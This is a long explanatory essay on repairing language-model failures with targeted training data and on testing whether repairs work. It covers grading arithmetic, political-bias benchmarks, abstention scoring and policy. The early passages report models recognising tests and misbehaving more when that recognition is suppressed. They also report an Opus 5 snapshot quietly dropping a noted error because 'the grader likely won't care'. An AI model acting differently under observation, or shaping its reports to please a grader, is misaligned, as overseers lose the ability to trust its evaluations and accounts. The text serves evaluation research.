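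The researchers then suppressed three internal directions related to testing in 200 scenarios where the model often mentioned being tested. Suppressing one of them made the model mention tests less and misbehave more, such as by accepting claims of permission that it couldn't verify. Suppressing the other two had smaller or less consistent effects. But suppressing unrelated directions, such as one representing the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, sometimes changed misbehaviour by a similar amount. Some of the increase in misbehaviour may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of which direction is suppressed.

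Self-preservation and power-seeking stayed rare throughout, which is the most relevant result for blackmail. This is evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 behaves well only because it recognises tests, but it is limited because the method did not remove all of that recognition. Anthropic remains fairly confident in its assessments, partly because earlier models behaved in real use much as their tests had predicted.

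A model that rarely mentions being tested may still be able to recognise a test. Claude Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than earlier models did, and Anthropic doesn't know why. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tested the model before its release, found that it did so in 9.8 percent of one set of trials. But when UK AISI asked it to tell real data from synthetic reproductions, it was right 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. UK AISI concluded that it could not be confident that good results on its tests reflected behaviour in real use.

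Such thoughts can stay hidden, as they did in an earlier snapshot of Opus 5. While auditing expenses, the model counted a charge twice. In its written reasoning, it planned to point out the overlap, but its internal state, translated into words, included "the grader likely won't care". The task did not mention a grader. The model left the note out of its final answer.

By September 2026, Anthropic was listing flaws in its simulated environments among the blind spots of its audit, because such flaws can reveal to a model that it is being tested. More realistic tests only partly solve this problem. UK AISI had earlier built a testing system realistic enough that models could not reliably tell real tasks run through it from the original data, but they could still somewhat recognise safety scenarios generated by the same system. A dilemma that gives a model a clear opportunity for blackmail may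 seem suspicious however carefully the emails are written.

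## When the data carry the designers' expectations

Like Anthropic in the blackmail experiments, many developers of targeted data judge their work by a standard they set themselves. The same team decides how a model should respond, has a generator write examples to match, and writes a rubric for an LLM judge based on the same decision. If the judge gives the model high marks, the team reports that it has corrected the failure. But wherever the team was mistaken, the model learns the mistake from the examples and gets high marks for repeating it.

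### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose the team labels 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 of them right. Its test counts an answer as correct if it matches the label. A model that has learned to copy the team scores 100 percent, although only 900 of its answers are right.

Now take a model that is right 95 percent of the time and whose errors are unrelated to the team's. It gets 855 of the team's 900 correct labels right, and these answers match. It also gets 95 of the 100 mislabelled questions right, but the test marks those answers wrong. It matches the team on only the five mislabelled questions where it makes the same mistake. Its score is

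(855 + 5) / 1,000 = 86 percent

A team that trusted the test would choose the copy, which makes twice as many mistakes.

The difference between score and accuracy depends only on the mislabelled questions. If the model is right on a share y of them, then

score − accuracy = 0.1 × (1 − 2y)

The test overrates the copy, whose y is 0, by 10 points and underrates the better model, whose y is 0.95, by 9. If the team doesn't know y, a model that scores 86 percent could be right anywhere from 76 to 96 percent of the time. Having the same team write more questions doesn't narrow that range.

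Copying the team can still improve a model. A model that was right 70 percent of the time, again with unrelated errors, would have scored 66 percent. If training turned it into a copy, its accuracy would rise by 20 points and its score by 34, so the test would exaggerate the improvement. Copying does harm on the questions that the model had answered correctly and its designers had answered wrongly.

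A second team's labels could show that the copy is the worse model, even if they are no more accurate than the first team's. If the second team also gets 900 labels right, and its errors are unrelated to the first team's, the copy scores 82 percent on the second team's labels and the better model still scores 86. However, people with similar training and sources tend to make the same mistakes. If more than 30 of the second team's 100 errors are also errors of the first, the copy again scores higher than the better model. An LLM judge that follows the first team's rubric is unlikely to be independent enough to help.

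### Historical images and pictures of nurses

All of this assumes that the questions have right answers. For some requests, the right answer depends entirely on a rule the designers chose, and a developer can cause problems by applying such a rule to matters of fact.

Google added images of people to its Gemini app in February 2024 and paused the feature within about three weeks because some of the images were inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan (2024), writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong*, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as people in particular historical contexts. The model also became more cautious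 than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

Raghavan doesn't describe the training data, so this is evidence about a designers' rule and not directly about synthetic examples. But the explanation seems to describe a lack of negative cases, the kind Forge generates to mark where a correction shouldn't apply. If the rule is to vary the people in a picture of football players, a picture of the American Founding Fathers is a negative case. The faulty version would have had a perfect score on a test that only measured variety in everyday scenes.

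Historical records establish who the Founding Fathers were, but no comparable source establishes what a picture of "a nurse" should look like. Suppose 90 percent of a country's nurses are women. Developers could aim for women in 90 percent of the pictures, to match the workforce, or in 50 percent, to avoid suggesting that nursing is a job for women. A model that meets either target exactly misses the other by 40 percentage points. A model that always draws the most common case shows women in every picture and misses both, so people who disagree about the target can still agree that this model needs correcting.

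Using the actual proportions still requires the designers' judgement, because somebody has to decide which country's nurses to count and in which year. The better choice may also depend on what the picture is for. Someone illustrating an article about today's workforce has a reason to want the actual proportions, but a hospital trying to recruit more men may want to show a higher share of them.

| Request | What settles the answer | What a test can establish |
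|---|---|---|
| What share of nurses are women? | Employment statistics | Whether the answer is true |
| A picture of the Founding Fathers | The historical record | Whether the picture is accurate |
| A picture of a nurse | The aim of the designers or the user | Whether the pictures follow the stated aim |
| Should the government pay nurses more? | Values, together with facts about the effects | Whether the facts are right and the arguments get the treatment the designers intended |

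Developers can train for equal proportions in the third row without affecting the first, but they have to check that the first hasn't changed. A model that draws equal numbers of male and female nurses should still answer "90 percent" when someone asks what share of the nursing workforce is female. Wang and colleagues found that telling models to avoid bias turned some correct answers about occupations into wrong ones.

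### xAI's plan to rewrite the corpus

In June 2025, Elon Musk announced a much more ambitious correction for Grok, the model developed by his company xAI. He wrote in a post, reproduced in VOI's *Elon Musk Announces Plans To Use Grok 3.5 To Re-investigate Human Knowledge*, that Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain on the result. His reason was that models trained on uncorrected data contain too much garbage.

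Ordinary training text contains many errors, and other developers also have models rewrite it. But deciding which of a text's claims are true is riskier than rephrasing it. Suppose 950 of 1,000 statements in a corpus are true, and the model that rewrites it judges 90 percent of statements correctly. It corrects 45 of the 50 false statements but makes 95 of the true ones false, leaving 900 true statements. When every statement is either true or false, the new corpus is exactly as accurate as the model that rewrote it, however accurate the original was.

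A model that changed only the statements on which it had high confidence might do better. But if the same model also graded the retrained one, it would find no errors whether or not it had been this selective, because the retrained model would have learned the grader's judgments.

Business Today (2025) reported that Musk also invited users to contribute "divisive facts", meaning statements that are politically incorrect but, in his view, true. Checking each statement would not be enough, because a collection of true statements can still mislead. For example, a model whose only data on a hospital are accurate reports of its failed operations will underestimate its surgeons' success rate.

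The closest visible result is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* (2026) describes it as starting from a copy of Wikipedia, to which Grok adds details and articles. Because Grokipedia is an encyclopedia for readers rather than a training corpus, its launch doesn't show that xAI retrained Grok on rewritten text.

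Grokipedia shows what can happen when one model both writes the text and decides on corrections. Readers can't edit the articles, only suggest changes for the system to assess. PCWPlus' *Elon Musk AI-Wikipediája hónapok óta halott* reports an analysis of 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggestions, which found none that the system had accepted or rejected after 24 April 2026. The system had resumed processing suggestions by the end of September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). Adair's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026) nonetheless credits Grokipedia with finding obscure details that Wikipedia could learn from. So the rewriting may add information, as Musk hoped, but be worse at deleting errors.

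xAI had faced a similar problem with instructions. In February 2025, an employee changed Grok's system prompt so that it would ignore sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. The company confirmed the change but called it unauthorised, The Decoder reported. A change like this would be harder for outsiders to find in training data, where the deleted sources leave no instruction behind.

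### Training a model to undo censorship

Perplexity, a company that makes an AI search engine, started with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that already reflected someone else's expectations. The model avoids some political subjects or repeats the official position on them. Perplexity trained it further to remove this censorship, producing *R1 1776*.

Experts at Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and used them to build a multilingual censorship detector. They used the detector to collect 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored responses. The Decoder reports that Perplexity found getting good answers to these prompts one of the hardest parts, and that it has not disclosed exactly where the answers and the reasoning came from.

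In one eWeek comparison, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about Taiwan and Nvidia by repeating China's claim to the island, and made no financial prediction. R1 1776 gave a detailed analysis, including the risk that China might retaliate against American companies. R1 1776's answer is clearly more useful to an investor, but the comparison doesn't show that the analysis was right, because the answer is partly a forecast.

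Perplexity describes the model as unbiased, accurate and factual. In its main test, human annotators and LLM judges used more than 1,000 examples covering sensitive topics to assess how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. This measures the failure Perplexity set out to correct but not accuracy, so a model that readily gave invented casualty figures for the Tiananmen Square massacre could pass.

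Many of the censored topics involve matters of fact, and readers can check what a model says about those once it stops refusing to answer. Others, such as what Taiwan's status should be, also involve a political choice. For both kinds, readers would need to see the training answers to judge whether Perplexity replaced one government's line with a fair account or with another political line.

### Measuring political even-handedness

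Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in late 2025. In each test, the company that trained the model also set the standard and supplied the judge.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with each pair taking opposing political sides | About 500 on 100 topics, with five political slants for each |
| What counts as bias | Unequal help for the two sides; few counterarguments and refusals get separate scores | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving personal opinions, one-sided coverage, refusing without good reason |
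| Standard | Anthropic's list of ideal behaviours | OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour |
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 thinking |

#### Anthropic's paired prompts

One pair of prompts in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick.

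Anthropic also trains Claude towards the behaviour that the test measures. Since early 2024 it has used RL to reward responses that fit written character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Claude's system prompt includes instructions to follow the list of ideal behaviours, and Anthropic kept that prompt for the test but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The company acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may partly reflect this difference. But Gemini scored highest without a system prompt, which is some evidence that the test doesn't simply reward Claude's style.

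The choice of judge made only a modest difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of individual judgements of even-handedness, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. Anthropic concludes that the models are more consistent than people. Consistency is useful in a test, but people may disagree because they have real differences over what is fair.

The judges also applied the rubric differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which their ratings differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

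A more basic problem is that even-handedness can conflict with accuracy. Under the rubric, evidence should be similarly strong on both sides, and some prompts are requests for research that supports a position. If the research mostly supports one side, an accurate model should give that side better evidence, and it could score lower for doing so. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its ideal behaviours, but none of the three scores measures it. A model could also help both sides equally well and still pick the same one whenever it has to choose between them.

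Anthropic acknowledges many of the test's limits. The test covers mostly American politics, scores one response at a time and gives every topic equal weight. The company also notes that political bias has no agreed definition and that other measures could give quite different results.

#### OpenAI's five slants

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a neutral question for each topic, mildly liberal and conservative questions, and emotionally charged versions of those two. On a bias scale from 0 to 1, the highest scores among older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 percent.

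OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate its standard and used them to check the judge. Even these answers did not score zero. OpenAI attributes this to a strict rubric, but it also means that the rubric differs slightly from the standard. If a later model scored better than the reference answers, it would be hard to tell whether it was more objective or had only fitted the rubric more closely. This could matter because OpenAI built the evaluation to help train its models as well as test them.

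OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal prompts increased bias more than charged conservative ones. In one charged liberal prompt, the user asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. In its conservative counterpart, the user describes an invasion and asks why the military doesn't make the border safer. The prompts differ in wording as well as political direction, so the models may be responding to both.

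The company also applied its method to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. OpenAI notes that most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1 percent of responses were political, up to 1 percent of those could be biased without contradicting the estimate. The figure is a fair measure of how often users encounter political bias, but it shows much less about how the model handles political topics.

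### The US order on ideological neutrality

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its measure as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". In July 2025, the president had signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025), which restricts the language models that federal agencies may buy but does not regulate sales to private customers.

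The order sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires them not to manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

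One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order doesn't name the model, though the description fits Gemini. The order blames training that put DEI ahead of accuracy, while Raghavan says Gemini applied a rule meant for ordinary pictures to cases where it didn't belong. On either account the images were wrong, and the order's first principle is enough to rule them out.

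The second principle is much harder to apply to the picture of a nurse. The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI, but it doesn't define an unmanipulated output. Such an output could reflect the actual proportions in the workforce, or it could be whatever the model drew before any correction, which may be a woman every time. The order lets developers comply by disclosing their ideological judgements in documents such as the system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

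#### From principle to contract

The White House budget office issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), in December 2025. It leaves out the words "such as DEI" when it restates the second principle. Vendors must supply basic documents, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card, and give users a way to report problems. Agencies can also ask for the results of vendors' own bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

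The Department of Energy's instructions of the same title (2026) make such tests a contract requirement. Contractors must test for ideological and demographic bias, using pairs of prompts where feasible. If the government finds systematic bias, the contractor must correct it at its own expense, for instance by adjusting the model. If the contractor doesn't fix the problem in time, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

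This creates the conditions for Goodhart's law. A contractor whose model fails a prompt-pair test can generate thousands of similar pairs with matching responses and train on them until the model passes. The model might then treat both sides more fairly in general, or it might only have learned to write two essays of the same length.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, asked contractors in a March 2026 draft to make commercial efforts to comply with the principles, but its June draft required them to "ensure" compliance, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. Another firm, Alston & Bird, noted that the government could test models with undisclosed benchmarks.

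The version that took effect on 19 October 2026 is milder. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements have mostly disappeared. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually, and must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias. The government can still run its own automated assessments, including for "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

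The Pentagon has kept the original terms. Its 20 October guidance gives purchasing staff templates for applying both principles and treats compliance as mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Different departments could therefore set different requirements for the same model.

#### Who should run the test?

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that the budget office lets vendors evaluate themselves, although they profit from a good result and can tune their models to well-known benchmarks. She wants independent evaluations instead. She also criticises the government for continuing to use Grok after civil society groups, including her own, submitted examples of its conspiratorial and inflammatory content.

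EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, worries more that officials could use a vague neutrality standard to decide which models comply and to press developers to suit the administration's politics. With three other groups, it asked the GSA in August to drop the neutrality requirement because terms such as "objectivity" had no definition that developers could implement or measure. The final clause dropped most of the neutrality language, but the government kept its right to test for bias by its own criteria.

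Both objections are reasonable, and the arithmetic for the 1,000 questions applies to either judge. If officials write the labels, a model that copies them scores 100 percent. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to train on the questions, but also prevents anyone from pointing out a wrong label.

### What can be said for deliberate curation

One reply to these worries is that every training set reflects somebody's choices. Text from the web over-represents people who write a lot online, and the developers who collected it decided which sites to include. Hickok similarly describes bias as inherent in the data and design of all AI systems. A developer who refuses to correct a model on the grounds of neutrality is therefore also choosing a result. Leaving DeepSeek-R1 alone, for example, would have preserved the choices of those who trained it.

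Deliberate choices can also be easier to inspect. A critic can read a written rule and a few thousand examples, but not several trillion tokens of web text. If the team with 1,000 questions published its labels, other people could look for the 100 mistakes, and the team could correct both the training data and the test. Anthropic has released the prompts for its political test and the instructions for its judge, so anyone can run the test with another judge or dispute the rubric. However, published questions can end up in training data, although this is less of a concern when a developer publishes the training examples and keeps a separate test private.

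These benefits depend on developers publishing the material. Perplexity's undisclosed sources are a bigger weakness than its point of view, because outsiders can't check the answers. Publishing only general principles isn't a full substitute, since two developers could both promise objectivity yet write very different examples.

Developers can also consult other people before they settle the rule. OpenAI has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum. People who disagree with the designers are more likely to notice their mistakes, so they can serve as a useful second team, but only if their objections can change the labels. OpenAI also lets users adjust ChatGPT's tone and style without changing the facts. A similar setting might be the best solution for pictures of nurses, because users could choose between the actual proportions and equal ones.

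Outside critics can show that a label is wrong when it states a fact, but when it expresses a choice, they can only explain why they would have chosen differently. A developer who has trained a model to show men and women in equal proportions can truthfully report that women appear in 50 percent of its pictures of nurses, but that test can't show that the model is unbiased.

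## Judging whether the failure has been repaired

To judge whether refusal training worked, developers must first decide how many points to give "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each response right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, but its rubric suggests that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

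### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If a right answer gets one point and anything else gets zero, a model should always guess. A guess at someone's birthday with a 5 percent chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while declining to answer scores 0. Kalai and colleagues compare two imaginary models with the same knowledge. One declines whenever it is unsure and never hallucinates, while the other guesses. The one that guesses scores higher on almost every test that developers compete on. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few hallucination tests can help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. Their argument is about incentives, and they don't measure how much the benchmarks have shaped any model's training.

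Subtracting points for errors changes the incentive. If an error costs k points and declining costs nothing, a model that has a probability p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p)k

by answering. Suppose it should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t. The average then has to be zero at p = t, so t = (1 − t)k, which gives

k = t / (1 − t)

With this penalty, answering earns more on average than declining when the probability of being correct is above the threshold, and less when it is below. An error costs 1 point if the threshold is 50 percent, 3 points at 75 percent and 9 points at 90 percent. (The paper gives 2 points for 75 percent, but its formula gives 3.) At a threshold of 75 percent, a model that gets three answers right and one wrong earns 3 points and loses 3, which leaves it with the same score as if it had declined all four.

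Some exams for people achieve the same effect by giving credit for blanks. The American Mathematics Competitions award 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer, so a student should answer only if the chance of being right is above 25 percent. A blind guess among the five options has a 20 percent chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions. Otherwise, a model's score depends on whether its caution happens to suit a penalty it wasn't told about. Stating the threshold also lets developers ask the same questions at thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent. A model that can gauge its own confidence should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, and more than 90 percent of its answers at the highest threshold should be right. A model that has only learned to refuse unfamiliar names will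 probably decline the same questions every time. However, ConfQA's model hallucinated far more without its special prompt, so developers should also test models without the threshold instruction.

It is less clear that every test should have a penalty. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding one to SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software. In announcing a newer test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis argues that nobody should make up facts, but that attempts which might not work are useful in coding. The right penalty probably depends on how easily the user can check the result. A programmer can run the code, but someone who asks for a person's birthday usually can't check the answer quickly.

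### A better model with a lower score

Phi-4's developers give an example of a model that improves while its score falls. SimpleQA's official F1 score is the harmonic mean of two percentages: right answers as a share of all questions, and right answers as a share of the questions attempted. A small model that guesses at everything might get 6 percent right and 94 percent wrong. Both percentages are then 6, and so is the F1 score. After refusal training it might get 3 percent right and 3 percent wrong, and decline the other 94 percent. The two percentages are now 3 and 50, and the F1 score is

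2 × 3 × 50 / (3 + 50) ≈ 5.7

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | F1 | Right − wrong | Right − 3 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 94% | 0% | 6.0 | −88 | −276 |
| After training | 3% | 3% | 94% | 5.7 | 0 | −6 |
| Always declines | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The training removed 91 of every 94 errors, but F1 fell slightly. The number of right answers minus wrong answers, which is the score for a confidence threshold of 50 percent, rose from −88 to 0, the same score as a model that always declines to answer. At a threshold of 75 percent, the trained model scores worse than one that always declines, because only half of its answers are right. Developers therefore have to choose the threshold before they see the results, or they can pick whichever one makes their model look best.

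### When a model earns its score by declining

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, designed AA-Omniscience to penalise guessing. The test asks difficult questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software, and tells models to answer only if they are confident. Its main score runs from −100 to 100:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

It also has a hallucination rate:

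hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not the share of its answers that are wrong. A model that always declined to answer would have a hallucination rate of 0 percent and a net score of 0. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, acknowledge that such a model would have come fourth out of the 36 they tested at launch.

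Scores have risen a lot since then. On the current board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79 percent. The difference between the two is the share of questions it gets wrong, about 12 percent. Its hallucination rate is those errors as a share of the 21 percent of questions it doesn't get right, or roughly 57 percent. The lowest hallucination rates on the board are 4 percent, for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, and 8 percent, for the small model LFM3-1.7B.

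A reader who looked only at hallucination rates would therefore miss the model with the best net score. The rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 10 errors out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 20 percent. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, its rate becomes 10/20, or 50 percent, although it still makes 10 errors.

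A more extreme case is MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only a billion parameters. It has the lowest hallucination rate, 1 percent, on the board for the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. On the model's download page, OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*, a user asked whether this was a mistake or whether the model was "almost the ideal Database/Knowledge Retrieval Engine". The developer, OpenBMB, replied that the result was not necessarily a mistake, but that a small model can get it by often refusing to answer.

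The other scores confirm this. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that the model declined the vast majority of the questions and had a net score of −1. Its caution is a real advantage, since some models of similar size that usually guess scored between −83 and −89. But a net score of −1 and a hallucination rate of 1 percent mean that it answered at most about 1 percent of the questions correctly. The 1 percent hallucination rate also should not be compared with current rates. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, leaving out those that had become too easy or that the company had published, and that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

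A larger model from the same family, MiniCPM5-2B, is less extreme. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it attempted 29 percent of the questions and got 8 percent of the total right. Fewer than three in ten of its attempts succeeded, so it probably should have declined even more often.

### Measure errors and refusals together

Blanket refusal is the easiest false repair to detect. Developers need one set of questions that the model should decline and another that it should answer, and they should report both results side by side. When testing how the model handles facts it doesn't know, the second set can consist of questions about facts that the original model recalled reliably. When testing how it handles unanswerable questions, developers can pair each one with a similar question that can be answered.

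*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, on 263 pairs of twin tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail that makes it right to act in one and hold back in the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0. An agent that ignored the difference and acted at random with probability p would succeed on p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is at most 25 percent. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent, and 13 scored below 50 percent, though newer models may do better.

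The benchmark checks what an agent did as well as what it wrote. In one kind of failure, an agent cancels a flight, finds that it can't rebook, and only then reports the problem. A grader who read only the final message might count this as a proper refusal.

Errors can also rise when refusals fall. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found in 2025 that chatbots answered all of its prompts and got 35 percent wrong, whereas the year before they had declined some. Someone who saw only the errors might conclude that the chatbots had become less knowledgeable, without realizing that they also declined fewer prompts.

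This check requires little more than a second set of questions, and an outside reviewer can also run it. The main work is making sure that the twins are sound. Liu and colleagues generated theirs automatically. Three people each reviewed a sample of 100 and judged between 94 and 98 percent of them well designed.

### Train a control on the same amount of data

Training a second copy of the model on an equal number of ordinary examples, which don't target the failure, shows how much of the improvement comes from extra training alone. Those examples should come from an equally good generator. Otherwise, better writing in the corrective examples could also explain the improvement.

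A stricter control keeps the refusals but assigns them to questions at random. Suppose the training set has 1,000 questions with answers and 1,000 with "I don't know". The control set uses the same 2,000 questions, but the developers randomly choose which 1,000 get "I don't know" and give the rest correct answers. If a model trained on the control set reduces errors just as much without losing more correct answers, the original model has learned how often to refuse but not when. The control model also has to learn some unfamiliar facts, though, so a small difference between the two could have other causes.

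Each control requires another training run, preferably several, because results vary between runs. That may be practical for a small add-on but not for a large model, and outside reviewers usually can't do it. They can still make a cruder comparison with little effort. They take the original model's answers and replace some at random with "I don't know", until the share of these matches the repaired model's. If the repaired model has learned to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, it should keep more of its right answers than this random baseline.

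### Use tests written by other people

A test written by people who have not seen the training examples can reveal that a model has learned the training team's phrasing or mistakes, as long as the test writers don't use the same generator or sources as that team.

An outside test also stays the same when a developer changes how it measures its own models. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2 percent and then as 2 percent. The rate it gave for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2 to 9.4 percent, though neither model had changed. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. Both pairs of figures may be reasonable measurements, but by the first the new model hallucinates about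 a third as often as the old one, and by the second about a fifth as often.

Outside tests cost money to commission, and free ones may not match what the developer's users ask. For example, the Open Data Institute has released CitizenQuery-UK, an open benchmark on British public services, and reports high levels of inconsistency in current systems. This benchmark would suit a chatbot that helps with benefit claims better than one that answers questions about television manuals.

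Keeping some questions private helps detect whether developers have trained on the published ones. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of its test in October 2026, the scores of 86 models on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. But their developers had probably had no time to train on the newly published questions, so the comparison will be more informative for later models.

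### Change the situation

An independent test of obscure birthdays covers only that topic. An out-of-distribution test shows whether the model has learned to refuse only in response to a particular topic or wording. Anthropic's broad assessment served as an out-of-distribution test for blackmail.

Changing one feature of the test questions at a time helps developers see where the repair fails. After training a model on the birthdays of obscure people, they could ask for the founding dates of obscure organisations, then ask about the same people in another language, and then request short biographies instead of single dates. They should also include famous people, since refusal training does little for errors about familiar names. If the improvement holds in another language but not on another topic, they know to add training examples on more topics.

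The new test may be harder, so the model's score on it means little without a comparison. Developers should also give the test to the original model and the control, and check how much of the improvement remains. If the rate of wrong answers fell by 80 percentage points on birthdays and by 10 on biographies, most of the repair was specific to birthdays, unless the biographies had few errors to begin with.

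These tests are easy to run but harder to design. The people who wrote the training examples tend to think of situations that resemble those examples, so someone else should choose at least some of the changes. Developers must also avoid turning every failed test into new training data, because a test used for training no longer shows how the model handles something unfamiliar.

### Check answers in real use

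Users write vague questions, continue long conversations and rarely tell a model to answer only if it is confident. Checking real conversations therefore reveals when a repair depends on a test's special prompt, or when a model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* tests chatbots in conditions fairly close to real use. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and staff marked the repeated answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A few also contradicted themselves over time, which a test that asks each question once cannot detect. Full Fact chose the questions, so the results don't show how often ordinary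 users get wrong answers.

To measure that, developers need a random sample of conversations, with users' permission, and people to check the facts in them. The cost rises steeply when errors are rare. Let a and b be the error rates of the old and new models. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of conversations to check for each model is roughly

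7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

If the repair halves the error rate from 2 to 1 percent, detecting the improvement requires about 2,300 conversations each from the original and repaired models. At ten minutes per conversation, checking both sets takes nearly 770 hours.

Developers can reduce the number of answers they need to check by giving the original and retrained models the same questions from past conversations and checking only the answers that differ. But this doesn't show how users would have responded to the new answers, for example by rephrasing a question after a refusal. Some claims will also be impossible to check, and leaving them out makes a model look more accurate than it is if it hallucinates mostly about obscure subjects.

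### Keep one test for the end

A final test that nobody has looked at removes any advantage the winning data mix gained by luck. The developers should write down the scoring rule and the result they would count as success, choose the model, and only then look at the test.

Phi-4's developers came close to this by testing on 78 questions from mathematics contests held in November 2024, after they had collected their training data. They had settled their training methods before using the contests, but they chose the final model from three candidates after seeing the scores of the other two. They report that they based the choice on other factors and had not yet seen the chosen model's score.

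Each final test works only once. If the model fails and the developers change the data and try again, they have started to fit the test and need a new one for the next attempt. An outside body could keep the questions secret until the developers commit to a model, then publish them so that critics can check the labels.

### A worked verdict

Suppose a company's assistant invents facts about obscure people. The company trains one copy on 10,000 examples, including 1,000 questions about obscure people's birthdays with "I don't know" as the response and 1,000 about birthdays the model knows. It trains another copy, the control, on 10,000 ordinary examples. The company wants the assistant to answer only when it is at least 75 percent sure, so it deducts 3 points for each wrong answer. Before the final test, it decides to announce a general repair only if the score improves by at least 5 points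 per 100 questions.

The numbers below are invented. Each test has 1,000 questions, and each cell gives the percentages answered right and wrong. The model declined to answer the rest. The last column shows how the control would score if it declined as often as the repaired model, but at random.

| Test | Control | Repaired model | Control with random refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
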